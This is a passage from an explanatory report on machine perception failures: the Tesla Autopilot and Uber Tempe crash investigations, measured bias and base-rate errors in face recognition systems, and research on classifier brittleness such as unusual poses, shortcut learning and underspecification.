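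Tesla told the investigators that its vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat". The camera software at Delray Beach apparently detected the lorry some of the time, whereas the Williston data recorded no detection at all. Emergency braking required an object detected by the camera to match one detected by the radar, and at Delray Beach this never happened. Tesla added that it had not designed the warning and braking systems to react to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

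Braking at 7 m/s², the car needed 68 metres to stop from 69 mph, a distance it covered in 2.2 seconds at that speed. The lorry was crossing at 11 mph and the car struck its trailer just behind the middle, so the front of the lorry had entered the car's lane roughly 2.6 seconds before the impact. Software that reacted only to objects already in its lane would have had about 0.4 seconds to detect the lorry, confirm it and apply the brakes. Security footage shows the lorry starting to cross about four seconds before the crash. To use that extra time, the car would have had to predict the lorry's path while the lorry was still beside the lane.

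### A trailer seen from the side

On a motorway, the vehicles that matter most to a driver assistance system are the ones ahead, which its camera records from behind. The back of a car looks fairly standard, with two lights, a number plate, and wheels and a shadow where it meets the road. A trailer viewed from the side is a long blank panel with its wheels far apart. The lower edge of the trailer at Delray Beach was 1.1 metres above the ground, so the road would have been visible underneath. A detector trained mainly on vehicle rears could easily give this shape a low score. This is an inference, as neither NTSB report on the Florida crashes describes Tesla's training images. Tesla did tell the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. Researchers were by then testing classifiers on familiar objects in unusual poses, and some later Teslas hit overturned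 lorries, which also present a side that cameras rarely record.

Radar needs neither daylight nor contrast, but its speed measurement can't distinguish a trailer crossing the road at right angles from a stationary sign. A radar measures an object's distance by timing the echo of its radio waves, and its approach speed from the change in the echo's frequency. The frequency change gives only the speed along the line between the radar and the object. A trailer crossing at right angles has no motion along the road, so it approaches the car at the car's own speed, as a sign does. At Delray Beach, a stationary bridge, a sign and the moving lorry would all have approached at about 69 mph.

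A car that braked for every such echo would brake for signs and bridges. In a tweet quoted in *Tesla driver killed in crash with Autopilot active, NHTSA investigating*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the radar had not helped at Williston because it "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign to avoid false braking ...". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Fatality* (2016) likewise reports that Tesla indicated the system mistook the trailer's high, wide side for an overhead sign.

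A tweet and a second-hand summary are weak evidence for an engineering claim, and the claim does not appear in the NTSB's reports, but it is consistent with the physics. If Musk was right, the radar received an echo from the trailer and the software discarded it. The cause would then have been a filter that engineers had added to prevent a different kind of accident. Within days, Fortune (2016) had compared the crash with an earlier, non-fatal Autopilot incident and suggested that the two pointed to a very specific weakness.

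### When both sensors must agree

A car with two sensors can brake when either detects an obstacle or only when both do. Tesla required both for emergency braking. The car at Williston could in principle have braked for something its camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too.

The invented rates below show why an engineer might choose this rule. They assume that the two sensors make their mistakes independently.

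| What is ahead | Camera reports an obstacle | Radar reports an obstacle | Both must agree | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, seen from behind | 99% | 98% | 97% | 99.98% |
| Trailer crossing side-on | 40% | 20% | 8% | 52% |
| Overhead sign (should be ignored) | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% | 5.1% |

Requiring both sensors to agree before braking only slightly reduces the chance of braking for a stopped car, and it nearly eliminates braking for signs. A driver who passes 20 signs a day would get a false stop about once every 1,000 days, compared with about once a day if either sensor could trigger the brakes.

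The strict rule reduces detection almost exclusively for the trailer, where it drops to 8%, lower than with either sensor alone. A developer who tested only on the backs of vehicles would see 97% detection and have no reason to worry. The NTSB notes that the industry designed and tested its collision warning and emergency braking for vehicles travelling along the same path.

Real sensors do not fail independently. A high, flat trailer may be difficult for both the camera and the radar, or one may detect it when the other misses it. With the rates above, both could detect the trailer as much as 20% of the time or never, while the looser rule would detect it between 40% and 60% of the time. Inconsistent tracking makes detection even less likely. If the camera reports the trailer in 40% of frames and the software accepts the report only after five in a row, any given run of five frames meets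 that requirement only about 1% of the time.

Engineers can relax the rule, for instance by letting one sensor trigger a warning or gentle braking and requiring both to agree only for full braking. For this to have helped at Delray Beach, one of the sensors would still have had to detect the lorry consistently and early enough.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber's crash came between the two in Florida, and its car's sensors performed much better. The company was testing a self-driving system on a modified Volvo XC90 in Tempe, Arizona. The car had ten cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. Uber had mapped the routes in advance, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over when necessary. At 9:58 p.m., the car hit a 49-year-old woman, whom NBC Boston names as Elaine Herzberg, as she pushed a bicycle across four one-way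 lanes away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene.

The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The car was then about 110 metres away, and at 45 mph it could have stopped in 29 metres by braking at 7 m/s². The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what the software did in the remaining time.

| Seconds before impact | Category assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
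| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. This mattered because Uber's engineers had made the path prediction depend on an object's category, even though the car had to avoid her whatever she was.

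A program needs at least two of an object's past positions to predict where the object is going. Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg covered about nine metres in those 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. Projecting her path from her first few positions at the same speed would have placed her in front of the car. But each time the software changed her category, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not calculate her speed or direction and usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

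When the software kept Herzberg in one category long enough to build up a tracking history, it instead predicted her path using a "goal" assigned to each type of object. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane. So the software predicted either that she would stand still or that she would travel north in the lane beside the car. She was walking east, into the car's path, and neither prediction had her crossing it.

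At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the pedestrian as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. Three-tenths of a second later she was in front of the car, and that plan no longer worked.

People had decided in advance how the software should treat pedestrians who, like Herzberg, crossed away from a crosswalk, but NTSB documents describe the rule in different ways. The report says that the design did not allow for such pedestrians. Another NTSB document, quoted by NBC Boston, says that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the NTSB describes a milder limit, under which the system assigned no goal to these pedestrians but could still predict their paths from their observed speed.

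#### One second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay planned braking for one second in such an emergency, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took control. The company called this "action suppression" and was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

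After that second, the software would brake at up to its limit of 7 m/s² only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. When the suppression began, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her. If it had started braking then, under that limit, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from the same moment would have reduced the impact speed to less than 20 mph, which she would have been much more likely to survive. After the crash Uber dropped the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision,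 and let the braking build up four times as fast.

The car could have stopped in time by braking at about 4 m/s² when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking with pedestrian detection, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and Volvo had not designed the brakes to prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's commands should take priority, so that both could stay on.

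#### The operator

The person in the driver's seat was the last safeguard. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found from phone records that she was streaming a television show. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The investigators concluded that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

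Uber's software was still under development, and the company expected it to make mistakes, so its case for testing on public roads depended entirely on someone catching them. Uber had earlier put two people in each car but had removed one. It had video of its operators but rarely checked it. The NTSB regarded the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and faulted Uber for not preparing for it.

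### Three probable causes

The NTSB ends each investigation with a statement of probable cause. None of the three statements mentions a missed detection or a wrong classification.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Lorry driver failed to yield; car driver inattentive through overreliance on automation | Autopilot's design allowed long disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance |
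| Tempe, 2018 | Operator failed to monitor the road and the system, distracted by her phone | Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, and its failure to deal with complacency; pedestrian impaired and outside a crosswalk; weak oversight by Arizona |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Lorry driver failed to yield; car driver inattentive through overreliance on automation | Autopilot's design allowed disengagement; Tesla did not limit it to suitable roads; NHTSA had no method of checking such limits |

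Every row lists human error first. This partly reflects how the NTSB frames the question of cause. Drivers of Level 2 cars are responsible for watching the road, and Uber had given its operator in Tempe the same job, so a crash that an attentive person could have prevented counts as a failure of attention. The contributing factors matter more for preventing the next crash, and their wording became harsher between Williston and Delray Beach. The NTSB criticised how Autopilot worked in 2017, but by 2020 it was criticising Tesla for failing to restrict the system and the federal regulator for failing to check.

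Tesla had not acted on a specific piece of advice in the meantime. Autopilot required a fastened seat belt, but it would engage on almost any road with clear lane markings. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on "highways and limited-access roads", meaning roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps. Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, pointed out in a separate statement that US 27A is arguably a highway and that very few owners read the manual.

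After the Williston crash, the NTSB made two recommendations to Tesla and five other carmakers. The first, H-17-41, was to build in safeguards that would limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The second, H-17-42, was to develop a better way to sense whether the driver was engaged, because a hand on the wheel shows little about where someone is looking. The other five carmakers told the NTSB what they were doing or planned to do. Tesla never officially replied to either recommendation, though it did shorten the time before the hands-off warnings and lock drivers out of Autopilot if they triggered too many.

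Those changes could not have helped at Delray Beach, where the driver switched Autopilot on less than ten seconds before the crash and the first warning was due after 25 seconds. A camera watching his eyes might have helped. H-17-41 would have addressed both Florida crashes more directly, because it would have made Autopilot unavailable on either road. US 441 had 34 side roads and driveways in the five miles around the Delray Beach crash. The NTSB noted that cars could already use their location to identify the type of road they were on. Tesla said during another investigation that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The same disagreement later went before a jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

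### Classifier failure or design failure?

A good case exists for calling all three crashes classifier failures. A better detector would have reported a lorry in broad daylight at Williston, followed one steadily at Delray Beach, and recognised Herzberg as a person on foot. Uber ran the Tempe sensor data through its software of September 2018 and told the NTSB that the new version classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. (Uber did this test itself, and the new version also kept an object's past positions when its category changed, so the result does not isolate the effect of better classification.)

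Weak perception also helps explain the design limits that the NTSB criticised. In 2017 it wrote that Level 2 systems could not reliably identify and respond to crossing traffic. When NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, none said its emergency braking was designed for crossing traffic. They would probably not all have left out such a common danger if their sensors and detectors could have handled it.

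The case for design failure is strongest in Tempe. The sensors detected Herzberg's position for more than five seconds. The software misclassified her, but a rule written by engineers discarded her direction of travel whenever the classification changed, and other rules held back the brakes. Uber should have expected the classifier to be unreliable in a system still under development. A design that kept the record of her movement and braked for any object heading into the lane could have worked despite the wrong label.

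The causes of the Delray Beach crash are more mixed. To avoid it through perception, the car would have needed a detector that could track the lorry and a different rule for combining camera and radar data. A map would have been enough to keep Autopilot off that road. Williston is the hardest to judge because no images of the lorry survive. If the camera system produced no detection, the detector failed. If it gave the lorry a low score, or if a filter for road signs discarded the radar echo, the choice of threshold or filter was also partly to blame.

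NHTSA closed its own investigation, which included the Williston crash, on 19 January 2017. As the NTSB quotes it, the agency "did not identify any defects in design or performance" of the braking or Autopilot systems, nor any incident in which they had not performed as designed. This doesn't contradict the NTSB's finding that the car failed to identify the lorry, because NHTSA was comparing the system with its specification and with what other carmakers sold, neither of which covered crossing traffic.

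Under that approach, a manufacturer could leave a hazard out of the specification and let drivers use the system where the hazard was common, and the system would not count as defective when it missed the hazard. The NTSB had asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that carmakers limited Level 2 systems to suitable conditions. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so, but would act if it found a trend of safety defects or a system that did not perform as designed.

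## 2018–2020: Face recognition errors are measured

The investigators of the Florida crashes knew that a lorry had been in the road, so they could tell that the car had failed to respond to it. Police who search for a face don't know whose it is, and a false match can look as convincing as a true one. To count the errors, researchers have to run the software on photographs for which they already know the right answer. Two academics, a civil liberties group and a US government laboratory ran the best-known tests of this kind in 2018 and 2019. Each test measured something different, which people have often overlooked in later arguments about bias.

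### Guessing sex from a photograph

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, and compared their errors on lighter and darker skin. They graded skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin types. On this scale, lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing benchmark collection of faces and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection balanced by skin type and sex.

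When most faces in a collection are lighter-skinned, a high overall score can hide a high error rate on darker-skinned faces. For example, a program that got 99% of lighter-skinned faces right but only 80% of darker-skinned ones would score 96.4% on the second of the older collections and 89.5% on an evenly balanced one.

Commercial face recognition programs did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Microsoft, which made one of the programs, quickly improved its results on Black women by balancing its training data. IBM also produced a better program, and its researchers concluded that skin type by itself had little effect. These findings are compatible, because a program trained on few Black women may have learned too little about their facial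 features, whatever their skin colour.

This work tested gender classification, not face recognition. A gender classifier assigns one face to one of two categories that its developers built in, whereas a recognition system compares two faces and scores their similarity. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's study of demographic differences, complain that people had widely cited such work as proof that recognition was biased. They still call it a cautionary tale, because it showed that a person's demographic group can strongly affect how well a program handles their face, which was a good reason to test recognition systems too.

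### Twenty-eight members of Congress

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, an Amazon face recognition service that several US police departments were using. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*, the ACLU spent $12.33 to search for all 535 members of Congress in a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reported that the software matched 28 members with other people who had been arrested.

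Eleven of the 28 (39%) were people of colour, compared with about 20% of Congress. If the errors had fallen on members at random, the chance of 11 or more being people of colour would have been less than 2%.

Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, which the company considered suitable for finding celebrities on social media. Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for police work. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) makes the same objection and calls the test "intentionally skewed". The ACLU replied that setting such a low default with so little guidance was itself dangerous.

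The test doesn't show what Rekognition would have done at a 99% confidence threshold, but a police department that never changed Amazon's default setting would have been running the system the ACLU tested. MIT Technology Review's *Lawmakers will look more closely at facial-recognition software* reports that Amazon also said police should use the tool only to "narrow the field", which leaves the rest of the checking to the officer.

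Amazon's second objection was that if the arrest photographs included a disproportionate number of people of colour, members of colour had more chances to resemble somebody in them, even if the software treated every face alike. The ACLU's figures don't show how much of the disparity came from this effect and how much from a fault in the algorithm. The distinction makes little difference to someone the police are searching for, though, because police search arrest photographs too.

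### How a search multiplies small errors

Each of the ACLU's 535 searches compared one face with 25,000 photographs, for a total of about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 falsely matched members matched only one photograph, the software was wrong in about one comparison in 480,000. Because each search involved so many comparisons, 5% of the searches still produced a false match.

Police databases are far larger. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of ten million photographs will put about ten innocent people above the threshold:

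10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the culprit is in the database, the officer will probably see about 11 names. If not, the officer will see about ten, all of innocent people. The officer can't tell from the list whether the culprit is in the database.

Grother and colleagues use the same calculation in reverse to choose a threshold. To return a stranger in only one search in 100 from a database of a million people, a system needs a false match rate of one in 100 million. One-to-one checks usually use rates between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, so this is at least a thousand times stricter.

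What an officer most needs to know is how many of the people above the threshold are in fact the person in the picture. Over many searches, that share is

*qh* / (*qh* + *Nf*)

where *q* is the chance that the culprit is in the database, *h* the chance that the software finds them if so, *N* the number of photographs and *f* the false match rate. The table uses one false match in a million and assumes that the software finds 99% of culprits who are in the database.

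| Photographs searched | Innocent people above the threshold | Share who are the culprit, if certainly in the database | Share if there is an even chance | Share if the culprit is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| 1 million | 1 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 10 million | 10 | 9% | 5% | 0% |

The software and threshold are the same in every row, but a match that is almost conclusive in a small database containing the culprit is weak evidence in a large one.

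A similarity score depends only on the two photographs being compared, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance of guilt. The score does not account for the size of the database or the chance that the culprit is missing from it. Developers also choose their own scales. In NIST's tests, the threshold at which searches for white men returned a stranger three times in 10,000 was 1.743 for one algorithm and about 2,180 for another. Either company could convert its scores to a range from 0 to 100 and add a percent sign, but that would not make them probabilities. Even a correct match only identifies the person in the picture, who may have been an ordinary customer.

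### NIST compares 189 algorithms

Grother and colleagues ran a much larger study than the two tests of 2018. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US arrests, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

The rate of false matches, in which an algorithm matched two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the rate of missed matches between two pictures of the same person usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration photographs, false matches were most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among eastern Europeans. In the arrest photographs, the rate was highest for American Indians and also high for African Americans and Asians. Women had two to five times as many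 false matches as men in most of the one-to-one tests, and rates were higher for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged.

These gaps arise partly because nearly every system applies a single threshold to everyone. If an algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group, more of those pairs will score above the threshold and be falsely matched. The most likely reason for the higher scores is a lack of training images from that group. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces, which suggests the developers' training data affected the error rates. NIST did not test this or any other explanation.

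The study also exposed a problem with advertised error rates. Testers had often measured false matches by pairing people at random, so many comparisons were between people as different as an old man and a young woman from another continent. Grother and colleagues found that the rate rose as they made the pairs more alike in age, sex and country of birth. They cite an earlier experiment for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people by age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as random pairing. The table above assumes that every comparison carries the same risk, but an innocent man in a database is much more likely to be falsely matched in a search for a man who resembles him than in a search for a woman of a different age and ancestry.

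Missed matches followed a different pattern. Among the arrest photographs, the algorithms missed Black people least often, though NIST suspected that the number of years between the two pictures might explain this. At the border, where photographs were taken more quickly and in worse conditions, the algorithms tended to miss people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often than others. Better photographs reduced the misses and the gaps between groups, but false matches still differed substantially between groups even when the photographs were good.

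#### The exceptions

Grother and colleagues detected no gap in false matches between demographic groups for some search algorithms, and they name products from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. NEC's was, by many measures, the most accurate they had tested, so fairness between groups did not require giving up accuracy. Most other search algorithms did have a gap, and black women commonly had about ten times as many false matches as white men or black men.

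When police search without a threshold, the candidate list is the same length whoever is in the picture, so an algorithm whose error rates vary less between demographic groups makes less difference. Grother and colleagues call differences in the false match rate "immaterial" in this case, because the outcome depends on how the human reviewer responds.

A stricter threshold also has limits. When NIST raised one algorithm's threshold until only one search in 10,000 returned a stranger, the algorithm missed half of the people who were in the database. Twins and siblings probably explain much of this. Identical twins produced false matches at every practical setting. According to the National Academies, they account for about 0.4% of American births. A database of ten million Americans would include roughly 40,000 of them.

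### Later tests in the United States and Britain

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best result by any algorithm in NIST's test of searches with mugshots improved fivefold between 2020 and 2025. The leading system missed 0.05% of people in a database of 1.6 million and returned a stranger in 0.3% of searches for people who weren't in it. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claimed first place in most categories of NIST's latest search test, including all those using mugshots.

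The 2025 figures imply a false match in about one comparison in 530 million. At that rate, a search of ten million photographs would wrongly match about 0.02 innocent people on average, instead of ten. If there were an even chance that the culprit was in the database, 96% of the people above the threshold would be the culprit. The base-rate problem is severe for an average algorithm but much smaller for the best, if the picture is as good as a mugshot.

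Gaps between groups have persisted in the best systems. In NIST's one-to-one tests in March 2025, the top ten had on average 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for eastern Europeans. For the top system, the Federation gives a false match rate of about one in 50 for West African women over 65 and one in 15,000 for eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Estimates for such narrow groups are noisy, and mislabelled photographs, which may be more common in some countries, can be counted as false matches. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice the gap between racial groups is closer to a factor of 1.5. He sees his customers' systems in use, but he also has a commercial interest in the gap being small.

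The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* argues that such ratios need context, because the absolute difference between groups is often below one percentage point and many algorithms find 98–99% of true matches in every group. That is reassuring for unlocking a phone, but in a large search even a tiny absolute difference matters. If the excellent system above had a false match rate 100 times as high for one group, the rate would still be only about one in five million. But if the ten million photographs all showed people from that group, each search would return about two innocent people, and the share of returned people who were the culprit would fall from 96% to 21%.

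British tests show that the gap can be just as wide in a system that police use. Quinn reports that when the National Physical Laboratory tested the Police National Database's algorithm, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 5.5% of Black subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 0.04% of white subjects. The rate for Black subjects was nearly 140 times the rate for white subjects. A rate of 0.04% is one error in 2,500 searches, so a few more errors would change the ratio substantially, but not the direction of the gap. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* adds that the differences by sex, skin colour and age were statistically significant at a threshold of 0.8.

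How often police searches return false matches depends partly on how many are for people who aren't in the database, a figure nobody has published. Suppose half of the 25,000 searches a month were for such people. At the laboratory's rates, about five searches a month would return only false matches if everyone pictured were white, and nearly 690 would if everyone were Black.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only a week before the results came out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Police chiefs had known of the bias since at least 2024, when they raised the threshold to reduce it. They then reversed the change because forces complained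 that they were getting fewer potential suspects.

The Home Office has since bought another algorithm and planned to trial it operationally in early 2026. It says police can use this algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups. It also had the laboratory test an Idemia algorithm for a planned national matching service. The Home Office still relies on human review, and police leaders have reissued their guidance on that review.

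The evidence for this safeguard is weak. The Federation cites studies in which people missed many of face recognition software's errors, partly because people and software struggle with the same faces. People also tend to recognise faces of their own race more accurately, so a reviewer may repeat the software's bias. The order of the results can matter too. Grother and colleagues describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to miss the right person if that person was far down the list. A police inspectorate is due to examine how British forces use the system, and could find out how often operators accept a match to the wrong person.

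### From mugshots to surveillance stills

Supporters of face recognition can cite Grother and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that neural networks had made recognition remarkably tolerant of poor photographs, and that two pictures with moderately poor exposure could still match. They also defended NIST's use of clean images, which critics said did not reflect everyday use, by pointing out that many official uses involve good portraits because governments had spent years improving the photographs.

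Police stills come from cameras that were not set up to take portraits. NIST's 2019 study included no surveillance video or internet photographs, and the tests behind the recent accuracy figures also use fairly good pictures. One NIST result suggests that accuracy can fall quickly when pictures are worse. According to the Federation, the best system for mugshots missed about one person in 500 on that task, but about one in 30 when it compared pictures from a self-service kiosk with visa photographs. People at a kiosk are at least close to the camera and roughly facing it. The Federation expects performance on surveillance images to be much worse, and cites some evidence that gaps between groups also widen as the task gets harder.

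The kiosk figure counts missed matches, and whether a miss harms an innocent person depends on the threshold. Blur and shadow usually lower the right person's score. With a strict threshold, the search then returns nothing and the police lose a lead. Without a threshold, the right person drops down the list or off it, and strangers appear at the top. A poor picture can also raise a stranger's score, as happened with the 32-by-24-pixel face in Grother's slides. The same can happen when the database contains a similarly blurred picture of somebody else. Police can therefore reduce the danger without changing the algorithm, by refusing to search with poor pictures or by setting a threshold.

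Nobody has reliably measured accuracy on surveillance stills at scale. Researchers have millions of named passport and arrest photographs, but no comparable collection of security camera images in which each person's identity and demographic group are certain. A US intelligence research agency has released a benchmark based on surveillance video, which the Federation describes as a start. New York's police made 2,878 arrests in five years with the help of face recognition, but measuring accuracy would also require knowing how many searches failed and how many of those arrested were the right person. Georgetown Law's *A Forensic Without the Science* warns that courts could approve the method before anyone has shown it to be reliable, as they did with earlier forensic techniques.

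There is therefore good evidence that modern algorithms are highly accurate on mugshots and passport photos, but their accuracy is largely untested on the pictures that lead to many police searches. According to Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, two British forces knew from NIST's results that their algorithm performed well, but still asked the National Physical Laboratory to examine how it performed in operation.

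Grother and colleagues recommend that owners measure a system's accuracy on their own images. A police force could do this with stills from solved cases in which fingerprints, DNA or other independent evidence had established who was in the picture. The sample would still overstate the software's accuracy if cases with clear pictures are easier to solve. To correct for that, the force would also need to record unsuccessful searches and the quality of the images used in them.

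## 2018–2022: Explanations for failure on unfamiliar inputs

Recognition of everyday objects is easier to test than face recognition on security-camera stills, because anyone can say what an object is, but researchers need to know who is in each still. From 2018, researchers showed classifiers ordinary things at odd angles or in new places, without altering the images to deceive them, and models that scored well on standard tests often failed. Several groups then tried to explain these natural failures, the deliberate attacks of the previous years, or both, and their explanations point to different remedies.

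### Strange poses, new places and a second test set

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested whether Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, could recognise objects from unusual angles. The researchers bought about 100 three-dimensional computer models and used the 30 most realistic, which were 20 vehicles, including a school bus, and 10 street objects, such as traffic lights. From ordinary viewpoints, the classifier labelled 83% of the computer-generated pictures correctly, compared with 77% of real photographs, so their artificial look was not the problem. When the researchers placed each object at random angles, positions and distances, the classifier was right 3.09% of the time for the median object.

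Many of those poses would never occur on a road, so this doesn't mean a car would fail 97% of the time. Small changes in pose are more relevant to driving. The researchers started from poses the classifier got right and looked for the smallest rotation that made it fail. This was typically about 10 degrees for an object rotating on the spot, as a vehicle does when it changes lane or turns a corner, and 8 degrees for one tipping forwards or backwards.

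Other models failed on most of the same pictures. AlexNet misread 99.9% of those that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence, though it misread nearly every random pose anyway. The YOLOv3 detector, trained on a different set of images, misread 75.5% of those pictures.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested whether a model could recognize familiar kinds of animal in new places. The model learned 15 kinds of animal from pictures taken at ten locations in the American Southwest by camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals set off. It misclassified 19% of pictures taken at those locations on other days, and 41% of pictures from nine new locations in the same region. Cropping the pictures closely around the animals cut these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high in new places. The background was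 probably only part of the problem, since lighting, camera type and viewing angle also varied between locations. Researchers still test models on these pictures, and *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with photographs from the Serengeti to study recognition across continents.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to reproduce the original ImageNet test as closely as possible. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, which they understood to be the source of the original test images, and paid workers to select them under instructions that closely matched the originals. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model that did best on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

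One suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the original test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that their pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the pictures that the workers agreed on most, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test.

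Much of the drop came from the way they had measured difficulty. They had matched new pictures to old ones by the share of workers who picked each picture as an example of its category. With only ten or so workers per picture, that share depends partly on luck. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the shares again and corrected for the resulting bias. This left only 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of the 11.7-point average drop unexplained. Anzaku (2024) suggests in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* that pictures with more than one valid label may account for some of the remainder. The ImageNet result is therefore much weaker evidence of brittleness than it first appeared, but the failures with strange poses and new places do not depend on this measurement.

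### Shortcut learning and underspecification

A classifier learns whatever separates the categories in its training data, which may not be the object itself. Suppose half the animals in a training set are cows, 95% of the cows stand on grass, and 95% of the other animals do not. A model that detected only grass would get 95% right, both in training and on test images from the same source, but it would miss a cow on a beach. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that many rules can score well on a test that resembles the training data, but that only some of them are what the developers wanted.

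Shortcuts have turned up in medicine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so training a model to be as accurate as possible on those images would favor using them. The model would not have those marks to rely on for a patient whom no doctor had yet examined.

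Shortcuts are not the whole explanation, because models trained in the same way on the same data can fail differently. D'Amour's group trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. The copies scored almost identically on the ordinary test, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so one copy could easily score 17% and another 22%. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.

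The group calls this underspecification, because the training data and the test do not determine which of many equally accurate models the developer gets. They found it in medical models too. Ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed for their final training. Two versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for images from the four types of camera used in training, but differed in reliability for images from a fifth type.

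Chance explains only a small part of the failure on pixelated images, though. The average copy lost 56 points, and changing the seed usually shifted the result by only two or three. Underspecification explains why a developer can't predict which copy will do best in new conditions, but the copies must all do badly because of something they share, such as their training data or design.

### Non-robust features

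Shortcuts like grass and ink are easy to see once someone points them out. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers also rely on patterns people cannot see, and that adversarial examples work by changing those patterns.

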